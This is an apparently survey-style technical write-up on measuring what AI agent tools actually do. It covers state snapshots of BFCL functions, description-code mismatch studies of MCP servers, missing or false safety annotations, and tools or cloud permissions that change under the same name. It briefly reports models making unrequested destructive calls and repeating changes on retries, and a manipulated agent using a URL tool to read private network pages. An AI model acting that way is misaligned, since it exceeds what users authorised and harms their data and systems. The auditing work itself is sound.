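$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(x, x') : \text{id}(x) = \text{id}(x') \text{ and } x \neq x'\}$$

Some fields, such as an "updated_at" time, differ from run to run, so Pysklo and colleagues list fields to ignore. That list needs care, because an analyst who ignored every timestamp would wrongly conclude that query_user_profile changes nothing.

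### 128 functions in eight simulated services

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, applied the method to all 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil et al. (2025) call the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and a car. The simulators are ordinary programs that anyone can run, so the snapshots could include private variables that BFCL's own scoring skips.

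The researchers left four items out of the snapshots. Three are unsurprising, such as a clock reading. The fourth is a price quote that get_flight_cost stores for book_flight to use. If the snapshots had included it, get_flight_cost would presumably have counted as a write.

They took test calls from three places:

- BFCL's 800 reference solutions, which use only 81 of the functions.
- 4,388 logged conversations in which six models had attempted the tasks, complete with realistic mistakes.
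- Calls made for the purpose, from up to 40 different states per service, with arguments borrowed from the reference solutions or invented to fit the documented types. The target was 20 successful calls per function.

Write f(S) for the state after calling a function with particular arguments in state S. The function is a write if f(S) ≠ S for any successful call, and a read otherwise. A write is idempotent if repeating the call changed nothing further in every one of the purpose-made tests:

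$$f(f(S)) = f(S)$$

By these rules, the paper's text counts 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes are not idempotent. Its table has 78 reads and 49 writes, and lists cd, the command that changes the current directory, separately. The discrepancy is probably due to contact_customer_support, which is a read by the rules because it changes nothing in the simulator. Reviewers later judged it destructive, and the table seems to count it as a write. The text's 49 writes would then include cd. Recalculating the reviewers' agreement from the disagreements listed in the paper gives the published figure only under this explanation.

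Kovalenko and Redchych also argue that labelling functions by hand is error-prone. Their examples come from their earlier work, *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), whose hand labels classed cd as a write and mv, which moves a file, as destructive. Neither label is clearly a mistake. cd meets the new paper's definition of a write because the snapshots included the current directory, and mv is on the new paper's final list of destructive functions.

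Idempotence is a better reason to run the code, since it is hard to guess from a tool's name. Deleting a file with rm is idempotent because the second attempt fails and changes nothing. The same goes for cancelling an order. Copying a file with cp isn't idempotent. Whether cd is idempotent depends on its argument. Moving into a named folder is idempotent, but "cd .." goes up another level each time.

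A model taking the benchmark has much less information. The 128 function descriptions cover arguments and return values, but none indicates that a call deletes, sends or pays. Names such as delete_message and book_flight make some of the effects obvious, but the model has to infer the rest.

### Which changes are destructive?

Snapshots show what changed but not how much it matters. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it can't be undone or if it affects a third party. That includes erasing or replacing data, contacting people, moving money and operating physical equipment. In their earlier paper, they give the example of sending an email, which only adds a message to the mailbox but can't be taken back once the recipients have read it.

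They first searched the diffs for candidates, looking for removed entries, changed balances and new entries in someone else's inbox or timeline. Then four annotators, the two authors and two language models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), labelled all 128 functions without seeing each other's answers.

On the 49 writes, the four raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two models agreed with each other on 48 of the 49, but this is less reassuring because they come from the same company. The second author differed most from the others, marking six functions as destructive that no one else did, including three that operate a car's brakes. That author worked from a summary sheet, while the other three also had the simulators' source code, which may account for some of the difference.

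Three functions split the humans from the models.

The function echo can overwrite a file's contents. The models labelled this destructive and the humans didn't. The models' label is easier to defend when the file had something in it, because the old text is gone from the second snapshot and nobody can restore it unless they read it beforehand. But echo can also write to a new file, which destroys nothing, so any single label for it will be wrong for some calls. An analyst could avoid this by labelling each call from its own diff.

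The sides were reversed for rmdir, which removes an empty directory. The humans called it destructive, and the paper defends this by saying that a removed directory can't be restored. That seems too strong, because the directory was empty and mkdir can make a new one with the same name. An analyst could test this by running mkdir after rmdir and comparing a third snapshot with the first. If they match, the removal was reversible, at least in the simulator. On a real file system, the new directory might have a different owner or access rights.

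No number of snapshots can settle the third case, create_ticket, because the diff shows one new record, just as it would for a private note. According to the models' answers, filing a ticket reaches support staff, but the humans thought it didn't. The simulator has no support staff, and in a real deployment, whether a ticket pages someone depends on where the company installs the tool and who watches the queue.

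Kovalenko and Redchych resolved all the disagreements by calling a function destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 functions. This is a cautious choice for a safety measure, but it has a large effect on the counts, so a count of destructive calls means little without the list of functions used. In the same recorded conversations, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by the first author's labels and 201 by the final list, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

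### Comparing the change with the promise

An analyst who also has the tool's description can check whether the call's effects match it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) did this for 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. For three of the benchmarks, they turned each tool's described behaviour into conditions that a program can test, each citing the text it came from. They read the fourth benchmark's code by hand.

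The refuel_data tool adds data to a customer's phone plan. Its documentation includes the rule "Line status must be Active". The checking program found a suspended line in the test data and ran the tool on it. The tool call succeeded, added 40 gigabytes and created a bill for $80. Someone had commented out the code that enforces the rule.

Several of the other tools do less than advertised. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, it gets a message that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the change. The MedAgentBench paper documents this deliberate design, but the agent never sees the paper. The grader also uses the success message as evidence, so the published success rates for such tasks, from 0% to 71.33%, measure whether a model sent the right request.

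Bellibatlu and colleagues tested all 25 state-changing tools that they identified in the security benchmark AgentDojo, and at least five didn't match their descriptions. One can switch a scheduled payment to recurring but can't switch it back, and it returns "updated" either way. Another cancels a calendar event, which according to its description will no longer appear, but both tools that list events still return it. Researchers wrote these tools for a benchmark, so the rate of one in five doesn't carry over to commercial services. It does suggest that honest authors often get descriptions wrong, since the benchmark's makers gain nothing from inaccurate ones.

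The researchers found all eight defects in the main audit without running the tools. They found seven by reading code and one with a simple program that scans code for suspicious patterns. The snapshots then confirmed most of them. In a later test on 11 AgentDojo tools that nobody had suspected, the snapshots revealed one new defect, the calendar event that didn't go away.

### States that nobody tried

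A single observed change proves that a function writes, but a function that leaves every snapshot unchanged may still write under conditions the tests didn't include. For example, a profile lookup that also deletes expired accounts would look read-only in any test copy where no account had expired.

Kovalenko and Redchych's test calls include about 16 successful ones per function. If an effect occurs in one call out of 20, independently each time, the chance that none of the 16 calls shows it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For an effect that occurs in one call out of 100, the chance is 85%. The logged conversations add calls to the functions that models use often, which makes it less likely that an effect goes unseen. One weather function always returns an error, and the researchers classed it as a read because it changed nothing in 82 failed calls.

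Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much their tests missed by planting defects in real benchmark tools. Of the 44 defects whose results they could score, the checker caught 11. In 29 of the 33 misses, one of their conditions covered the defect, but their test calls didn't expose it. Either the calls didn't reach the altered code or the alteration didn't change behaviour. Catching these defects required more varied test data, such as a suspended phone line or a booking with two passengers, rather than better descriptions.

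### Effects outside the snapshot

In the simulated trading account, place_order doesn't take any money from the balance, so a diff of the account would show a new order but no payment. For contact_customer_support, a diff would show no change at all. Kovalenko and Redchych relied on the annotators for such cases, so the labels for some of the most consequential functions come from people's knowledge of the world rather than from running them.

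Other effects stay inside the service but are hidden. BFCL's scoring compares only public variables, so a model can move to the wrong directory without penalty until a later call exposes the error. Kovalenko and Redchych could avoid missing such changes because they had the simulators' code. Someone testing a commercial service usually sees only what its read operations return.

Those operations can also lag behind. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services modelled on common commercial ones. In one, searches of sent mail are two minutes out of date, and one social platform has no way to list posts. Li also made some requests time out but still take effect between 40 seconds and two hours later. A snapshot taken right after the call would show no change, so the analyst would record a write as a read.

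Waiting longer helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. Li proves this for agents that check whether a failed request went through before trying again. However long they check, a slow enough request can take effect afterward. When the first request was still on its way, strong models made the change twice in 56% of runs. The same argument applies to an analyst deciding when to take the second snapshot. For grading, the simulated services kept a ledger of every effect, and Li let all pending requests finish before reading it. An analyst who controls the test copy can do the same.

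### Services that can't be copied

Nobody outside Slack or Google can copy their actual services for testing, so Pysklo and colleagues built replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, covering 108 endpoints. They aimed to match the real services only for the requests their benchmark's tasks use, and tested the replicas against the live services.

The replicas deliberately leave out internal side effects such as notifications, on the grounds that the agent can't see them and they don't matter for scoring. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent completes its task, but it makes the replicas unsuitable for measuring effective authority, because such a measurement should catch effects like the invitation emails a calendar sends. More generally, the researchers worked from public material such as documented data and response formats, and a replica built that way will reproduce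 an undocumented effect only if its builder already knew about it.

A test account on the real service avoids this problem. An analyst could create an event with a guest whose mailbox they control, then check it. But they would have to know to look there, and they couldn't reset the service afterwards or see its internal records.

Companies that already run agents can also use their logs as evidence. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models use documentation, records of the state before and after calls, or both to infer what each of 100 invented tools requires and produces. They then checked whether a filter using the results would offer an agent the right tool at each of 283 steps. With one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, the filter offered the right tool in 84.1% of steps when the model had worked from documentation and in all of them when it had worked from the before-and-after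 records. For example, several models inferred from the documentation for a calendar search that the tool produces a list of events, but the next step needed the identifier of a particular event.

The perfect score was easier to get because the records came mainly from successful runs of the benchmark's own tasks, and the test followed the correct steps for those same tasks. The "effects" also include information the agent gains, which isn't a change to the service. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real logs are biased towards common workflows and may never show a tool's rarer effects. For example, a company could log thousands of profile lookups before one involved an expired account.

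## Checking tool descriptions and safety labels against the code

Running a tool shows what it changes, but someone first has to build a test copy of the service and fill it with realistic data. That is manageable for 128 functions but not for the tens of thousands of tools that MCP servers offer. Many servers have public code, so an analyst can read the code and compare it with what the author wrote about the tool. Two large studies did this in 2026, using language models for most of the reading.

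### Comparing a repository's documentation with its code

Li and colleagues, who wrote the query_user_profile example, built a program called MCPDiff and ran it on 10,240 servers from online marketplaces. MCPDiff builds a call graph and follows each chain of calls to its end, starting from functions that nothing else calls. A language model then summarises what each chain does. A model also lists the features mentioned in the repository's documentation for human readers, such as its README file. MCPDiff turns both lists into vectors, rows of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and uses them to estimate how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers.

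| Agreement between documentation and code | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The study's main finding, that about 13% of servers have substantial mismatches, combines the last two rows, which total 1,393 servers, or 13.6%. The rate varies by marketplace, from 11% in one to 14% in another and 22% in a third.

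MCPDiff ignores features that the documentation claims but the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden behaviour. That suits a study of excess authority. But a model choosing a tool normally sees the tool's own description, not the README. So a server with a short README and a careful description of every tool would score badly, even though its tools would not mislead an agent.

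Descriptions fully match the code for 53% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, but for only 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars and 4 of the 19 with 10,000 or more. This is probably because popular projects have more functions and few READMEs list them all, rather than because popular projects are more secretive.

Two of the study's examples are also hard to interpret. The code of mcpx-py, a framework for building MCP software, contains an undocumented function called killtree that stops any running process and everything that process started. This would be alarming in a tool, but killtree may not be one, because MCPDiff starts from any function that nothing else calls, whether or not an agent can reach it. The documentation of longport-mcp, which connects agents to a trading service, leaves out submit_order and cancel_order. Someone who relied on the documentation when installing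 it could be badly surprised that it can submit and cancel orders, though a model that saw tools with those names probably wouldn't be.

### Comparing each tool with its own description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared each tool's code with the text a model receives, which is its name, input format and description. They write Φ for a tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and call a tool T inconsistent if

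$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

A description doesn't match the code if their functions differ or if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. It is therefore a mismatch if the description lists a function that doesn't exist, but listing an effect that never happens is not.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types, and illustrate most of them with a tool whose description is "Search local files by name."

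| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code does more than the description says | It searches cloud storage too |
| Overclaimed function | The code does less | The description also promises a cloud search, which the code lacks |
| Misclaimed function | The code does something else | It deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | The description is too vague to check | It says only "Process local files." |
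| Resource overconsumption | The tool uses far more resources than anyone would expect | It indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | The tool makes a lasting change | It opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Data leakage | The tool sends sensitive data elsewhere | It uploads the search term |

The last three are undeclared side effects. The version of query_user_profile that updates a timestamp would be a state mutation, and the one that deletes the record would be a misclaimed function.

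The program DCIChecker finds the function behind each tool and follows its calls into the rest of the project, up to three levels deep. Only 4.7% of the calls at that limit lead to more of the project's own code, so DCIChecker probably misses little by stopping there. It also lists calls that often have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions. It skips standard logging libraries so that ordinary logging doesn't count against a tool.

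A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks the description against the code under two separate prompts, a direct one about whether they are consistent and a reverse one about whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a type and a reason. If the answers differ, even only in type, the model gives a verdict under a third prompt, which contains both sets of reasons and an instruction to separate meaningful violations from trivial ones.

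The researchers checked 400 tools by hand to see whether the extra prompts helped. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Each row used the same model, code and descriptions, but changing the wording of the question raised recall from under half to 100%. A study that asked only whether descriptions were consistent would have missed more than half of the problems. The model needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools.

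### How many inconsistent tools did DCIChecker miss?

The recall of 97.5% is too high for the full collection because the researchers sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Each miss in the sample therefore represents many more misses in the collection.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 |
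| Of these, really inconsistent | 192 | 5 |
| Tools in the full collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Estimated number inconsistent | 1,831 | 378 |

On these figures, DCIChecker found 1,831 of about 2,209 inconsistent tools, a recall of 83%. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five misses, and the recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The precision needs no correction, because the researchers drew the flagged tools directly from DCIChecker's findings.

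The same choice of tools affects a comparison with MCPDiff. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description and reported that it caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, while DCIChecker caught 192. But those 192 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, which almost guaranteed it a high score.

The 280 inconsistencies that the researchers constructed are a fairer test. DCIChecker found 263 of them, and the rebuilt MCPDiff found 112. MCPDiff caught 38 of 40 data leakage cases and 26 of 40 state mutation cases, but only 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions, which it wasn't designed to find.

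### Why the two main figures can't be compared

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.2% of those it checked. The figure of 9.93% in the paper's abstract is a share of all 19,200 tools. The inconsistent tools belong to 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

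The similarity between DCIChecker's 11% and MCPDiff's 13% is a coincidence and doesn't show that the studies agree, even though correcting for missed tools would bring DCIChecker's figure to 13.0%.

| | MCPDiff | DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Servers | Tools |
| Text it compares with the code | README and similar files | Each tool's name, input format and description |
| Counts promises that the code doesn't keep | No | Yes |
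| What it takes to be counted | Agreement below 80% | One inconsistency |
| Languages | Several | Python |

The server-level mismatch rates from DCIChecker and MCPDiff aren't directly comparable. DCIChecker's is 35% and MCPDiff's is 13.6%, but MCPDiff would class a server with nine documented functions and one hidden one as mostly matching, and so leave it out of the 13.6%. If MCPDiff counted every server short of complete agreement, its rate would be 48%, higher than DCIChecker's.

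The 35% figure is also a poor guide to the risk from any particular server, because just 183 servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools, account for 60% of the cases. Servers with several inconsistent tools tend to repeat the same type of fault, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared templates and habits. An auditor who finds one misleading description should therefore check the server's other tools.

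### How many mismatches enlarge authority?

Many inconsistencies don't let a tool do more than its description suggests. The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, is overclaiming, where the tool does less than described. Other faults waste time without doing damage. For example, one tool is described as providing local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates, so an agent that calls it will only fail at its task.

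Undeclared side effects matter more for authority. They make up 24.8% of cases, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools checked. Those tools belong to at most 473 servers, or 21% of the total, so the 35% figure overstates how many servers have undeclared side effects.

Undeclared functions belong in the same count as state mutations, because a file search that also covers cloud storage reaches more than its description suggests. The two categories can also overlap. Shi and colleagues apply both labels to a tool that is described as saving generated code to a file but also makes the file executable.

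If n tools have an undeclared function as their main fault, the share of checked tools that do more than they disclose is

$$\frac{473 + n}{17{,}030}$$

The remaining 39.8% of cases involve undeclared, misclaimed or ambiguous functions. Overclaiming is the most common type, with about 675 tools, so the number of tools with undeclared functions (n) must be smaller, which keeps the total below 6.8%. Adding every misclaimed and ambiguous tool as well would give 7.2%.

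A range of 3% to 7% is therefore a fair summary, though neither end is exact. Shi and colleagues count each tool under its main fault, so the 473 may omit tools that overclaim and also make hidden changes. But the 473 also include tools that use a lot of disk space, which few people would call extra authority. The tools that DCIChecker missed would probably raise the count slightly.

### A trading tool, a PDF converter and a database tool

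The description of one trading tool begins "Submit an order to the MAX exchange" and includes a confirmation prompt that requires the user's explicit approval before execution. The code has no such step and sends the order straight to the exchange.

Shi and colleagues classify this as an overclaimed function and an undeclared state mutation. The second label is odd because an order is supposed to change the state of an exchange. The first fits their definition, but it groups the tool with those that do less than they promise, even though the missing function is a safeguard. A person who read the description would be granting authority to place only the orders they confirm, while the tool's effective authority covers any order the agent sends. Some overclaiming therefore does enlarge authority, and the 3% to 7% figure excludes cases like this unless DCIChecker put them under another type.

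The false promise could also lead an agent to submit a tentative order just to show the user what it would look like, expecting a confirmation prompt to appear before the order goes through. The tool's author may have assumed that the host application would ask for confirmation, but in that case the author promised something they didn't control.

The PDF tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR," but its code uploads the file to an outside service for conversion. Shi and colleagues take the description to promise that the conversion happens on the user's computer. "Local" could equally describe only the file, which would make the description true but incomplete. The upload matters on either reading, especially if the file is a contract or a medical record. But a checker's judgment of whether the tool's author overclaimed depends partly on what it takes "local" to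 describe.

The third tool's description is "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." Its code runs any SQL it receives without checking it and makes any changes permanent. Deleting the word "safely" would make the description match the code much better, but the tool would be just as dangerous.

### Accurate descriptions of tools that reach too far

As the salaries tool suggests, a description can match the code and still give a user little information about what they are granting. For this reason, *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which examines how MCP servers handle files, separates the question of whether a description matches the code from the question of whether the tool's actions are authorized. For example, a description can offer to collect local files without stating which folders are allowed. The paper's detector infers a boundary for each tool from its description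 and configuration, then tests whether the tool stays inside it.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a server called Markdownify. Its webpage-to-markdown tool was accurately described as "Convert a webpage to markdown". But the tool accepted any web address, including addresses on the private network where the server ran, so a manipulated agent could use it to read internal pages that outsiders can't open. The maintainers later blocked private addresses, which left the description exactly as accurate as before, though a user pointed out ways around the block.

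In the same study, 65% of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers had descriptions that stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned a security restriction. Short descriptions contain few claims that a consistency checker can compare with the code. An author can therefore make a tool less likely to fail the check by writing less, unless the description becomes so vague that the checker labels it ambiguous.

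### Missing and uninformative annotations

MCP's annotations are four optional hints about what a tool does. They should be easier to check than prose descriptions, because "read-only" is a definite claim. Neither MCPDiff nor DCIChecker examined them, and other researchers have mostly counted how often developers supply them.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those in MCP's official registry that users install through npm, a JavaScript package system, and run on their own computers. Afsar started each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials, and 195 ran. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers.

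Every server in the random draw that offered tools had annotations on either all of them (72 servers) or none (122). The 58.8% rate therefore depends heavily on a few large servers. One offers 300 tools, and if its author had made the opposite choice, the rate would have changed by almost 11 percentage points.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool list from all 9,234 remote servers in the registry and received 98,291 tools from the 4,838 that answered. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and set all four hints on every one.

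| Sample | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, installed locally | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Remote servers, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The rates differ too much for any one of them to describe MCP as a whole. The popular GitHub servers in the study by Shi, Fu and colleagues have the lowest coverage, although Afsar found the opposite for well-known servers.

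An annotation can also be present but add no information. The destructiveness hint appears on 65.8% of the remote tools, but for most of them it is redundant because the tool is also marked read-only, and a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of the tools have a destructiveness hint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as possibly destructive. Without the largest publisher, the figures are similar, at 11.7% and 3.2%.

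By subtraction, about 9.8% of the tools are labeled as able to change things but not destructively, three times as many as are labeled destructive. These non-destructive labels deserve more attention from an auditor than missing hints do, because MCP's cautious defaults already cover missing hints.

Most of the largest publisher's tools share one template that labels them read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. Those labels may be accurate if the tools all look things up. Trofimov and Novikov read the labels but didn't call any tools or examine their code, so their census can't show whether the labels are accurate.

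### False annotations

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring false labels in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of whether anyone approves a destructive call before it runs. They searched the code of 1,000 servers from the official registry for tools that might be destructive, and had two language models classify a sample of 366. After a third model settled the disagreements, 269 counted as destructive.

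The researchers then calculated what would happen if every host asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairings of a destructive tool with a host, the call would still run without approval. Because every host follows the same rule here, the figure is effectively the share of destructive tools that carry a false "safe" label and have no confirmation step of their own. The calculation gives extra weight to less popular servers, which the sample under-represents.

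The true share is probably higher. The search relied mostly on words such as "delete" in tool names, and it missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 servers that the researchers examined in full. Including those tools raises the estimate to at least 10.6%.

Some of these labels may be defensible. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can send messages, whereas MCP's hint applies only if a tool may do more than add data. Sending an email only adds data, so an author could follow MCP's wording by marking such a tool non-destructive and still appear in the 5.4%. The models also labelled some reversible actions as destructive, such as renaming a project. Two people checked 60 of the labels, and their judgments implied that about 12% of the tools counted as destructive shouldn't have been.

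More importantly, 5.4% and 10.6% are shares of destructive tools, while the figure that matters to a client relying on safe labels is the share of those labels that are false. In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 tools, 200 of them destructive, a 10.6% rate would mean about 21 destructive tools falsely labeled safe. Those would make up 7% of all safe labels if 300 tools carried one, but only 3.5% if 600 did.

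Yao and colleagues' estimate also counts false "non-destructive" hints and false "read-only" hints together, although they are different mistakes. It excludes tools marked read-only that make small, harmless changes, such as updating the time of last access.

No published study seems to start from tools marked read-only and check whether they write. Such a study would not be especially hard to do. An analyst could sample 400 of these tools, taking only a few from each server because developers seem to annotate a whole server at once, then read the code for writes and confirm suspicious cases with snapshots. If 5% of the labels were false, the sample would contain about 20 of them, and the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

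A study that checks read-only labels against code would have to report separate counts for tools that write timestamps and tools that delete data. The label is false in both cases under MCP's definition, but a combined total wouldn't show whether the tools were deleting people's data or recording who had viewed it.

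## Tracking tools and permissions that change under the same name

An auditor who compares a tool's description with its code learns only whether the two matched at the time. The tool's author can later change either one, and the vendor of the service it uses can change what the tool's credential allows, without renaming the tool or the permission.

The author could reword query_user_profile's description, add an argument to its input format, or add the line of code that updates last_access. The database vendor could independently add operations to the permission that the tool's server holds. These four kinds of change need different checks. The simplest uses a *hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a text or file and that changes if even one character does.

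| What changes | How to detect it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Compare a hash of the tool's definition with a saved one | Any change in what the tool does |
| Input format | Use the same hash, if it covers the whole definition | A new treatment of the same inputs |
| Code on the user's computer | Compare hashes of the program and everything it depends on | Changes in remote services that the code calls |
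| Code on someone else's server | Repeat old test calls and compare the responses | Anything the test calls don't reach or the responses don't show |
| Operations under a permission | Compare saved copies of the vendor's list | Changes that the vendor's list doesn't show |

Code takes up two rows because a user can inspect a program they have installed but not one that a stranger runs.

### How fast do registry entries change?

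Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of MCP's official registry from its saved history. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers over 88.6 days, from the end of April to late July 2026. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry, which includes its version number, and hashed the description separately. Over a 30-day period, the entry changed at least once for 11.9% of the servers present at the start, and the description changed for 3.3%.

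"Description" here means a blurb of at most 100 characters about the server, not the text a model reads when it chooses a tool. The registry doesn't contain the tools' input formats or behaviour. Bharti's 3.3% is therefore at best a stand-in for how often tool descriptions change, and it doesn't measure how often the code changes.

Someone who knew only the daily rate of change would get a very different monthly figure. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries change. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

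$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} = 35.8\%$$

This is three times the measured figure, and the gap grows with time. By day 89 the formula gives 73%, while Bharti measured 19%, though the 19% comes from a few overlapping groups of early servers.

The formula fails because the same servers keep changing. Among 1,000 servers, the daily rate would produce about 440 changes in a month. If those changes were scattered at random, they would reach 358 different servers. The measured rate implies that they would reach only 119, so each of those servers would have changed nearly four times on average. In the full data, Bharti counted 15,805 changes from only 4,652 servers. The busiest 5% of all servers produced 61% of the changes, and three quarters of all servers never changed.

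New servers probably contribute to the gap too. They change most in their first weeks, and the daily rate includes them immediately, but the 30-day figure covers only servers that were there at the start.

Hashing every server's description works better than re-checking only the servers that change most, and it takes little compute. Across the whole registry, it would have flagged about 39 changed descriptions a day for someone to read. Bharti tested the narrower approach by ranking servers on their past description changes and selecting the top 5%, which caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. Past changes do predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had changed their description in the first 44 days, so the ranking couldn't distinguish among the rest. It also left out servers that joined the registry later, which made up about half of those that went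 on to change.

Bharti found the same problem in a safety scanner he ran himself. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) applied to a description the publisher had since replaced. About half of those were out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

Some server descriptions include the number of tools offered. Bharti recorded 248 increases in these numbers, including one from 8 to 27 in a day, and 17 decreases. Nobody checked the numbers against the servers, but if they are roughly right, a person who approves a server by name will tend to end up with more tools than they approved.

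Live servers can disappear much faster than their registry entries. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 41.6% were gone about three days later. By contrast, only 0.7% of the servers in Bharti's final count were missing from the registry at the end. The two groups differ, because Padilla's servers came from internet scans and code-sharing sites as well as registries. Some of the missing servers may also have been offline only briefly. But an auditor can't repeat a test on a server that no longer responds, even if its registry entry remains unchanged.

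### Seven changed tools, with the same version numbers

Finding out whether a tool's behavior changes over time requires calling it repeatedly. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 read-only tools on 16 published MCP servers, each fixed at an exact version. They made every test call three times to measure how much each tool's answers normally varied, then repeated the same calls on eleven occasions over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave answers that differed from the original answers by more than normal variation could explain, although every server's version number stayed the same.

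| Tools | What changed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | The weather |
| A tool that recommends AWS documentation | A few answers after one day, all of them by day 55 | The remote service it queries |
| Three tools on two locally installed servers | The wording of error messages | A different version of a library, fetched during a reinstall |

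In the last row, a software update changed the servers' behaviour while their version numbers stayed the same. The servers depend on a toolkit that accepts either of two major versions of a validation library. Developers are supposed to raise the major version, the first part of a version number, when they make an incompatible change. When the researchers reinstalled the servers at the recorded versions, the installer chose the library version afresh, and the error messages changed. The researchers hadn't recorded which library version had been installed before. A *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every component, would have prevented this change, but it wouldn't have prevented changes in the documentation tool's answers, which depend on a remote service.

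None of the seven changes is evidence that a tool's authority changed. A forecast tool that reports rain instead of sun, or words its errors differently, can do exactly what it could before.

The researchers left an eighth tool, which looks more worrying at first, out of their count because the server itself hadn't changed. The tool lists the folders that a file server may open, and after nine weeks it began to list a second one. Someone had renamed something on the researchers' own computer and left a link at the old location, so the server listed the link's target alongside the folder in its settings. These were presumably two names for one folder, so the server had no more access than before.

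Seven out of 59 is 12%, but this is not a reliable rate for MCP tools in general. The seven belong to four servers, and the researchers picked only servers that needed no login and had reputable publishers and many downloads. They also called only tools that read, so the census excluded tools that write, which matter most for authority.

### Permissions that vendors redefine

The permission behind a tool can also change while the tool stays the same. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, offers *managed policies*, which are named lists of permissions that AWS writes and maintains and that customers attach to accounts or roles. According to AWS's reference page for one of them, AWSSupportPlansReadOnlyAccess, AWS checks the policy's default version whenever someone who has the policy makes a request. An edit to that version therefore applies to everyone who has the policy, without a new grant. AWS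 created this policy in 2022 and edited it in 2024 under the same name.

In December 2021, an edit to AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy, the policy for AWS's automated support systems, added permission to read the files that customers keep in S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS (2021) removed the permission after eight and a half hours and called its inclusion inadvertent. AWS also said that nobody could have used it, because only a small set of support systems can take on the role and none of them has a function for opening such files. If that is right, the edit expanded the permissions listed in the policy without changing what the support systems could do.

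AWS has since expanded the same policy on purpose, without changing its name. AWS's documentation for China lists 145 permissions added in December 2025 and another 105 in January 2026, to help with troubleshooting. Its documentation for its separate European cloud lists an update that added 125.

AWS makes all changes to its managed policies public, so anyone can save copies and compare them. But the copies have to be frequent, because a program that saved one a day would have had only about a one in three chance of catching the 2021 mistake.

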